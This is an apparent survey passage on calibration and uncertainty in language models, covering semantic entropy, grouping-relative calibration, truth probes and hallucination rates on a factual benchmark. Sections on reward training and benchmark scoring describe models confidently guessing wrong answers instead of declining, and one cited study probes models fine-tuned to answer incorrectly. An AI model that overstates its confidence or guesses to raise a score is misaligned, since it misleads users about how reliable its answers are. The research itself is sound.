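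A classifier could also label each completion sampled from S-JEPA, and the entropy of the labels might be a better score than variance. If 25 of 50 samples showed a pedestrian and 25 a hydrant, the entropy would be $\log 2$, however close together the two were in feature space. If all 50 showed different stretches of pavement, it would be zero. But the classifier would need to work reliably on predicted features.

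## Why language models trained on tokens can be calibrated over meanings

Unlike S-JEPA's samples, a language model's samples are already sentences, so a person or another model can compare their meanings directly.

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If you ask for the capital of France, the model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each of these strings has its own probability. Training includes no explicit signal that the three answers mean the same thing.

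### Splitting the entropy of an answer

Let $A$ be a sampled answer to a question $x$, and let $B(A)$ be its meaning, such as "Paris". Since the answer determines its meaning, the chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(A \mid x) = H(B(A) \mid x) + H(A \mid B(A), x).$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the meaning, and the second is uncertainty about the wording given the meaning. Wording is the nuisance variable here, like the grass in a photograph of a dog.

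Suppose that 35 of 50 answers sampled from a model mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin. Suppose also that these shares are the model's probabilities, and that it has four equally likely ways of phrasing the answer for each city.

| Meaning | Answers | Probability of the meaning | Probability of each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 35 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Rome | 10 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Berlin | 5 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

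The entropy of the meanings is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}.$$

Four equally likely wordings add $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the strings have an entropy of 3.16 bits. If the model always gives the same answer to a second question, but in 16 equally likely wordings, those strings have an entropy of 4 bits, all of it from wording. A score based on strings would rate the second question as more uncertain, even though its answer never changes.

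Wording can also change which answer looks most likely. If the model could express the answer Paris in seven ways, each with probability 0.1, and the answer Rome in one way, with probability 0.2, then the most probable string would be the one meaning Rome, even though 70% of the probability belongs to Paris.

A true continuation competes for probability with other true continuations, as well as with other wordings of the same meaning. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The first figure is low because many other words would also make a true statement. Rescaling both figures by the number of plausible alternatives gave 0.58 and 0.001. A token's raw probability is therefore a poor measure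 of whether the resulting statement is true.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the first term of the split to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

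The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group to get $\pi(k \mid x)$, the probability of meaning $k$, and compute

$$SE(x) = -\sum_k \pi(k \mid x) \log \pi(k \mid x).$$

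Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. The researchers therefore averaged the log-probability over an answer's tokens, a correction they say has little theoretical justification. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace $\pi$, and this version worked about as well.

They tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. The table gives the average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

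| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal features | 0.687 |

Comparing the two entropies is the most informative, because they differ mainly in the grouping. Ignoring the wording raised the AUROC by about 0.1.

The grouping can also go wrong. In one test, the model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, whereas entropy over the strings did not flag it.

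Long passages need an extra step, because two samples of a biography might differ only in the order of their facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, then measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

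Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training data. The AUROC also doesn't measure whether an answer that makes up 70% of the samples is right 70% of the time.

### Calibration relative to a grouping

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, addressed that question. They begin with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and an answer and returns one of a finite number of groups. It turns the language model into a classifier over those groups:

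$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{a \,:\, B(a) = k} p(a \mid x).$$

Let $k^*$ be the most probable group and $c = \pi(k^* \mid x)$ its probability, which the researchers call the semantic confidence. In the example with 50 answers, $k^*$ is Paris and $c$ is 0.7. The model is calibrated relative to $B$ if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P\big(\text{the correct answer is in group } k^* \mid \text{confidence } c\big) = c.$$

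Among all questions with a confidence of 0.7, the most common meaning must therefore be right 70% of the time. The definition covers only the most common meaning. A stricter version would require the probabilities of all the meanings to be correct together, which is infeasible even to check when there are many meanings.

There is no obvious reason why a language model should meet this definition. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, minimises $-\log p(a \mid x)$ one token at a time on text that people wrote, and the groups do not appear in this loss.

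### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Suppose a model is miscalibrated, so that when it has a confidence of 0.7 in its top answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by making every string that expresses its top answer somewhat less likely on those questions.

To make this precise, multiply the probability of each string in the top group by $e^t$ and rescale so that the total is one again:

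$$\tilde p(a \mid x) = \frac{p(a \mid x)\, e^{t\,\mathbb{1}[B(a) = k^*]}}{1 - c + c\,e^t}.$$

The number $t$ may depend on the confidence $c$ but on nothing else. If the top answer is right with frequency $r$ at that confidence, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta(t) = \log(1 - c + c\,e^t) - r\,t.$$

The slope of this function at $t = 0$ is $c - r$. If confidence and accuracy differ, the slope is not zero, and a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and since $\Delta$ is convex, no value of $t$ can lower the loss. The model is therefore calibrated relative to $B$ exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every collapsing function, and also prove a version for approximately calibrated models.

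In the example, the best adjustment has $e^t \approx 0.64$, which lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on the choice between the top group and the rest falls from

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \quad\text{to}\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The loss falls by about 0.023 nats per question. The wording adds the same amount to the loss before and after, because the probability of every way of saying Paris shrinks by the same factor. A loss over strings can therefore push a model towards correct probabilities for meanings.

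### Which links are proved

The equivalence doesn't establish that real models are calibrated. That requires two further links, and the support for them is weaker.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a related but weaker statement |
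| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict which group its answer will fall into | Conjectured, with a proof that they are easy to represent |

The assumption about pretraining, which comes from earlier work by Jarosław Błasiok and co-workers, is that training would have found any simple change that lowered the loss. This is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one.

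The last link in the table is needed because the adjustment applies to whole answers, while the model chooses one token at a time. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the top group, given the tokens so far and a candidate for the next one. The adjusted probability of that candidate is proportional to its original probability times

$$1 - g + g\,e^t.$$

For the first token of an answer about France, $g$ is about 1 after "Paris", about 0 after "Rome", and still 0.7 after "The", since the sentence could go on to name any of the cities. After renormalization, "Paris" becomes about 14% less likely, "Rome" becomes a third more likely, and "The" stays the same. To make this change, the model must estimate $g$ for each possible first token before writing anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from these estimates,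 but their proof does not show whether training would find that circuit.

The model only has to predict its own answer, not the correct one. A model that does badly on geography questions can therefore still be calibrated, as long as its answers vary enough that its confidence is as low as its accuracy. Researchers can also check this condition without having the correct answers, which makes the theory easier to test.

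### What 650 evaluations found

The theory predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, will be calibrated when they answer directly. It does not predict this for models later trained on rewards or preferences, or for models that reason before they answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions were mathematics problems from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for an answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after written reasoning steps (chain of thought). For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped them, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer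 was right.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| With later training | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models were calibrated whether they answered in a word or a sentence, even though the examples for the sentence format deliberately varied the phrasing. In that respect, their calibration did not depend on surface form. Size also made little difference. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated too, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy among base models that answered directly. A smaller model can therefore answer fewer questions correctly than a larger one and still predict equally well how often it is right.

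Chain of thought made the base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always correct, but many individual chains reached wrong answers. If 60% of the chains reach the right number and the rest are spread over different wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6 while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 1. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself was not the cause.

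The effect of later training is clearest in three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained further on example answers, and a third that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theorem still applies to training on example answers because it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

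A small calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer 1 is right 60% of the time and answer 2 is right 40% of the time, and let $q$ be the probability of giving answer 1. The pretraining loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. The expected reward for a correct answer is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. A model that maximises the reward therefore gives answer 1 every time, with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6.

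Conversation format might also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Miscalibration after reward training seems avoidable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the model so that the distribution of meanings in its repeated answers becomes calibrated, without asking it to state a confidence. The paper reports that the resulting confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

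### Whether a model can predict its own answers

The experiments above compare broad categories of model and prompt. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly by measuring how well a model can learn to predict its own answers. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

For each GSM8K question, they sampled 50 answers from a base model and reduced each one to its final result. They then trained the extra weights to output such a result as soon as the model had read the question. If $p_\phi$ is the distribution that the adapted model learned, its remaining error is

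$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\phi(B(A) \mid x)\right] - H(B(A) \mid x).$$

The last term is the semantic entropy of the original model. Subtracting it means a model is penalised only for failing to predict how varied its answers are, not for the variation itself. With chain of thought, the extra weights would have to skip the reasoning and immediately state the result the reasoning would have reached.

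The test covered five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer formats. Models that predicted their own answers well were also well calibrated, which matches the theory. Prediction errors were large and calibration was poor only for the chains of thought and the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

These 15 cases come from one family of models and one set of problems. Most of the pattern is the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers, which could have other causes. The smallest model's sentences are therefore the most useful case, because they involved no reasoning steps and the prediction error still coincided with poor calibration. More cases like this would make the evidence for the mechanism much stronger.

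The theory may also explain why image classifiers are often overconfident when base language models are not. Language model developers usually stop training before the loss on new data starts to rise. Classifier developers care more about accuracy and often train past that point, so some adjustment would still lower the loss.

### What the grouping and the average leave out

The calibration is about meaning only because something outside the model groups the answers by meaning. In these experiments, the language model Qwen3-14B shortened full-sentence answers to their core and, for factual questions, checked whether two answers were equivalent. If Qwen3-14B had split the Paris answers into two equal groups, the confidence would have dropped from 0.7 to 0.35.

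The theorem holds for any grouping of answers, not just grouping by meaning. Answers could be grouped by their first letter, for example, and the mechanism predicts calibration for that grouping too if the model can predict the letter. Sometimes there is no single correct grouping. In the television service example, the most common answer has a confidence of 2/3 if the exact date matters and 1 if only the year does. A model could be calibrated under one of these groupings and not the other.

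Calibration is also an average over questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about geography and 100 about sport, all with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 90 of the geography questions and 50 of the sport questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on the 200 questions together, but underconfident about geography and overconfident about sport. Nakkiran and colleagues found that single models were calibrated on each of several question sets, and suggest that this is possible because the sets are easy to tell apart. A model might not be calibrated on a group of questions that it can't easily distinguish from others.

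The questions must also resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. If most texts on a subject repeat the same mistake, a model that reproduces those texts faithfully will be confident in the wrong answer.

A model can be calibrated on each question and still give inconsistent answers. Richardson and colleagues tested whether pretrained models' predictions satisfy logical relations. For example, a model should complete paraphrases the same way, and it should complete a statement and its negation differently. The models did poorly, and larger ones satisfied some of the relations less often than smaller ones.

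### When image features hide the ambiguity

Semantic entropy can miss the ambiguity of an image if overconfident visual features keep the sampled answers the same. For example, a model might call a bag that looks like a pouch a "pouch" in all ten samples, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

Huy and colleagues tested for this effect on questions that a model had answered incorrectly, so its uncertainty should have been high. They converted the features of each image region into probabilities over words and used the entropy of those probabilities to measure how definite the features were. For images with definite features, semantic entropy was low even though the answers were wrong, but it rose when slight noise was added to the image.

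Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, therefore samples one answer from each of ten noisy copies of the image and leaves the question unchanged. It groups the answers by meaning and picks a typical answer $a_k$ from each group. If $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d$ is a distance in meaning, the score is

$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(a_k, a_{k'}).$$

The researchers kept the question fixed because rephrasing it had a stronger effect than changing the image. When they varied both with Qwen2.5-VL, the most common phrasing accounted for an average of 54.3% of the answers in a group, and the most common noisy copy of the image for 38.8%. A score based on both would largely measure sensitivity to the wording of the question.

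The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. A-OKVQA contains ordinary photographs, while the other two collections contain images designed to mislead.

| Collection and model | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA, Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP, Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
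| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Most of the gain comes from the noise in the images. On A-OKVQA, ordinary semantic entropy over answers about noisy images already reached 0.761 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.775 with Gemma 3.

It is less clear that the score measures ambiguity. In VILP, the wording of the question suggests an answer that the image contradicts, so a person who looks carefully might have no doubt. A model that gives different answers after a little noise may just be unstable. When Huy and colleagues added noise only to the objects that the question and answers mentioned, the AUROC on A-OKVQA was 0.791, and when they added noise everywhere except on those objects, it was still 0.752. They take the first result as a sign that the score reflects relevant content, but the second suggests that much of the score doesn't depend on disturbing that content.

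Because the score depends on the distance $d$, it also shares a weakness of probabilistic embeddings. An even split between "husky" and "wolf" gets a lower score than an even split between "penguin" and "beaver".

### How often leading models guess

Most people use models with later training, often with reasoning as well, and calibration tended to fail under these conditions. Recent figures on such models measure how often they guess, which is related to calibration but not the same.

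Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions with open answers. The test scores accuracy separately from the "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the right one. These are the rates from late 2026, with reasoning effort at maximum for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and high for Gemini 4 Carbon.

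| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly. Its 4% rate applies to the remaining 52%, so it was wrong on about 2% of all questions and declined about half. Carbon answered 58% correctly and was wrong on about 5%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Carbon attempted a larger share than Argon did.

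These rates don't measure calibration error. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.2 in its top answer to each of 1,000 questions, and 200 of those answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it answers every question anyway, it gets the other 800 wrong and has a hallucination rate of 100%. Declining all questions with a confidence below 0.5 would reduce the rate to zero without changing the model's confidence. Conversely, a model that is right on 96% of the questions it chooses to answer is badly calibrated if its confidence on them is only 0.6.

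Whether a model guesses depends partly on how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* repeats Kalai and co-workers' 2025 point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. If developers deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when confidence was above 0.5.

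For calibration, Artificial Analysis uses a separate index, aimed at models that choose from a fixed list of options and output a probability for each. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen option, and $v$ is 1 when that option is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for a question is

$$50\,\big(1 + v - (p - v)^2\big).$$

A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 earns 9.5 points out of 100, while a wrong answer with a probability of 0.2 earns 48.

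## Whether features for truth survive a change of wording

The confidence scores discussed so far come from the text a language model writes or the probabilities of text it might write. A truth probe uses the model's internal features instead. As the model processes a statement, each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers usually take the hidden state $h$ of the last token, which can combine information from the whole statement, and train a small classifier on it to predict whether the statement is true.

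Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, use two simple probes. Logistic regression looks for the direction $\theta$ in feature space for which

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top h}}$$

best fits a set of labelled statements. The mass-mean probe needs no fitting. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average of the false ones, and uses the result as $\theta$.

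If rewording a statement moves its hidden state $h$ by $\delta$, the probe's score $\theta^\top h$ changes by $\theta^\top \delta$. Misspelling, reordering or translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so $\theta^\top \delta$ should be zero for these changes. Negation should reverse the score, so a probe that gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.9 should give "Paris is not the capital of France" 0.1.

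A probe can fail on reworded text for several reasons, and training a new probe on that text helps to tell them apart.

| Effect of the rewording | Probe trained on the original text | Probe trained on the reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| Moves all statements by the same $\delta$ | Ranks statements correctly, but its confidence can be wrong | Works |
| Changes the direction that separates true from false | Can fail | Works |
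| Makes true and false statements overlap | Fails | Fails |

### Ten models and increasingly strange wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested probes on the same altered text, so their experiments can detect overlap. They analysed over 2,000 probes on ten Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three contain questions, which the researchers paired with right or wrong answers. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, OpenBookQA often requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

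The study compared three methods: a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and uses the probabilities of its two possible replies. The alterations to the statements were one to five typos, stray punctuation as often as every five characters, the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, machine translation into French and Spanish, and negation.

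To measure how unfamiliar the wording was, they used perplexity. For a statement with tokens $u_1, \ldots, u_N$, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(u_i \mid u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could check perplexity against it. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain six-token sequences that appeared less often in the training text (a correlation of −0.69).

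All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B on the original True-False statements, but their AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar. Haller and colleagues summarised each decline by fitting a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A slope of zero means that unfamiliar wording makes no difference. The table gives the slopes for the neural network probe on six of the models.

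| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |

Llama 3.1 8B's features for truth were no more robust on the MMLU questions it answered correctly. The AUROC on those questions started higher than on the full set but fell at least as steeply.

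### Whether larger models are more brittle

The largest model had the steepest slopes, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its features are the most fragile. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but if they had rescaled both variables to a variance of one, no slope could be below −1. The values look more like percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity, which would make the slope depend on how widely a model's perplexities vary. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.78 in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in one and from 10 to 20 in the other. The slopes are then −0.5 and −2, although AUROC fell by the same amount in both. Larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexities are lower, which could make their slopes steeper.

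P(True) showed the opposite trend on True-False, with slopes of −0.71, −0.64 and −0.37 for the Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The largest model's own judgement of a statement therefore degraded less than the probe on its hidden states.

Similar caution applies to Gemma's flat slopes. The linear probe on Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, as would a probe that never rose above chance. For a related reason, Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes. Its AUROC started at only 0.59, so it had little room to fall.

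The slopes may also differ between subjects partly because their AUROCs started at different levels. Questions in professional medicine had an average perplexity of 5 and a slope of −2.25, while those in electrical engineering had an average perplexity of 19 and a slope of −0.20. Haller and colleagues conclude that familiar subjects aren't necessarily learned more robustly. But electrical engineering started at an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for medicine, so its AUROC had less room to fall.

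### The features, the probe or the text

Training a new probe for each alteration rules out the possibility that performance declined only because the old probe used the wrong direction. If even the new probe can't separate true from false statements, the features themselves are the more likely cause.

The evidence is inconclusive, because the researchers chose the layer for each probe using the original text and then kept it for the altered text. They also tried only six layers, and in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, they tried none between the 28th and the last eight. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that truth probes were most accurate in the middle layers of every model it tested, so a better layer for the altered text might have been among those they skipped. The probe also uses only the last token, and reordering a sentence changes which word comes last.

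Damage to the text could explain part of the decline too. A typo that turns "1879" into "1829" can make a true statement false while its label stays "true". If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each class becomes wrong this way, even a perfect judge of truth has an AUROC of only

$$1 - \varepsilon,$$

or 0.90 if 10% are wrong. Most typos hit less important characters, however, and Yoda's word order keeps the meaning intact, so damage is unlikely to explain everything. People could judge the same altered statements, which would show how much of the meaning remains recoverable.

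The effect of translation is harder to interpret. Translation lowered the AUROC a lot without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the drop. The translations might contain errors, or the model might be less accurate on some facts in French than in English.

Negation left the AUROC of both probes unchanged, which Haller and colleagues take as evidence that the features are robust to it. But a probe could pass this test even if the model's features didn't reflect the word "not" at all. Negation flips every label, so a new probe trained on the negated statements could do as well as before by learning the opposite direction. A stricter test would mix plain and negated statements in one training set, so that the probe couldn't succeed without using the "not". P(True), which has no probe to retrain, did get worse on negated statements.

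### The search for a shared direction

Researchers had earlier asked whether one direction in a model's representations could separate true from false across many kinds of text. Liu and colleagues first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, whose tasks were absent from the training data. Average accuracy rose to about 70% with Llama 2 7B and 77% with Mistral 7B. As few as ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount. They took this as support for a universal truth direction.

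An accuracy of 70% means many errors, and the experiment changed the task without deliberately distorting the wording. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes later research in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, but failed on tasks that required other skills. The researchers concluded that models have several separate representations of truthfulness.

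*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), helps explain such failures. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict how good a model's answers were, then tested them on datasets increasingly unlike their training data. They scored a perfect ranking of the answers as 1 and a chance ranking as 0. With short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on one dataset from a different task. The probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases.

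But new linear probes trained on each dataset still worked well, so the information was still in the hidden states and only its direction had changed. This doesn't contradict the findings of Haller and colleagues, who damaged or rearranged the statements themselves.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes generally became worse at recognising correct answers when models were asked to add a one-sentence explanation, although the answers were no less accurate. On new datasets, simple probes on raw hidden states also lost much of their advantage over probes on more compressed features, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

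### Rewriting medical questions

Most tests of transfer change the subject, style and source of the questions at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested these changes separately. A language model rewrote 500 medical exam questions, with right and wrong answers, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. The researchers trained linear probes on the textbook version, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775.

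| What changed | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Source of the questions, MMLU | 0.12 |
| Source of the questions, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues describe the probes as largely robust to style. The clinical notes and casual versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, so the wording was unfamiliar. But changing the style lowered the probes' AUROC to 0.775, which removed about a third of their advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5). The loss in AUROC ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 depending on how the researchers chose the layer. Training on all four styles recovered much of the loss.

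The largest drop, on MedMCQA, doesn't seem to come from wording. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the format of the original exam, the AUROC stayed at 0.56. They suspect that the wrong answers in MedMCQA are more deceptive. The probes also tended to reject correct sentences that contained a negation. Training a probe only on negated text would not reveal this problem.

Paraphrasing can hurt a probe much more when the probe was trained on a narrow set of questions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models that had learned to give wrong answers. An "honesty direction" fitted to the original questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, even when only individual words differed. A near-perfect result on the original wording is therefore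 weak evidence that a probe has found anything related to honesty.

### Separating meaning from wording

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (May 2026) looked for directions that follow meaning in general rather than truth. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each made up of an original sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?", 20 paraphrases of it, and 20 sentences with other meanings, such as a question about France's currency.

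For each group, the method has three steps:

1. Subtract the hidden state of the starting sentence from those of the others. Half of the sentences in each group serve to find the directions, and the other half to test them.
2. Compute one matrix, $S_{\text{same}}$, for how the hidden states vary across paraphrases, and another, $S_{\text{diff}}$, for how they vary across changes of meaning.
3. Find the directions $v$ with the largest ratio

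$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{diff}}\, v}{v^\top (S_{\text{same}} + \epsilon I)\, v}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose changes of meaning cause a variance of 5 along one direction and 2 along another, while paraphrases cause 4 and 0.1. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the ratios are 1.25 and 20. The first direction varies more with meaning, but the method ranks the second higher because wording barely affects it.

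The directions with the largest ratios form the semantic subspace, and everything at right angles to them counts as nuisance. In nine models, only about 1% to 2% of the squared distance between the averages of different groups was in the nuisance part. The researchers also replaced the semantic part of one sentence's hidden state with another sentence's and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning within the same group, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

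The separation is incomplete, because swapping the nuisance part also changed the output, even between paraphrases. The sentences were synthetic too.

These findings are compatible with truth probes being brittle. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each group, whereas a truth probe needs a single direction that works for all statements. They also tested fluent paraphrases rather than text full of typos. Finally, a representation of meaning can be stable without including a feature for truth. For example, a model could represent "Rome is the capital of France" the same way in every paraphrase without marking it as false.

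### Probing for uncertainty instead of truth

A probe can also predict how uncertain the model is about its answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers over different meanings. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high and low entropy at a chosen threshold and trained logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

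Training the probe requires sampled answers but no reference answers to check them against. Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state, so the model doesn't have to generate ten answers. The probe distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and worked almost as well before the model had written anything.

The researchers also tested whether the score changed when it should. They gave Llama 2 7B each question with a passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although the probe had never been trained on questions with such passages.

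One of the best results was on a biomedical dataset, where the probe did very well even in early layers. It was probably just detecting yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers.

Kossen and colleagues compared entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On familiar datasets, both detected wrong answers about equally well. On new datasets, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by 2 to 11 percentage points on average depending on the model. The entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world.

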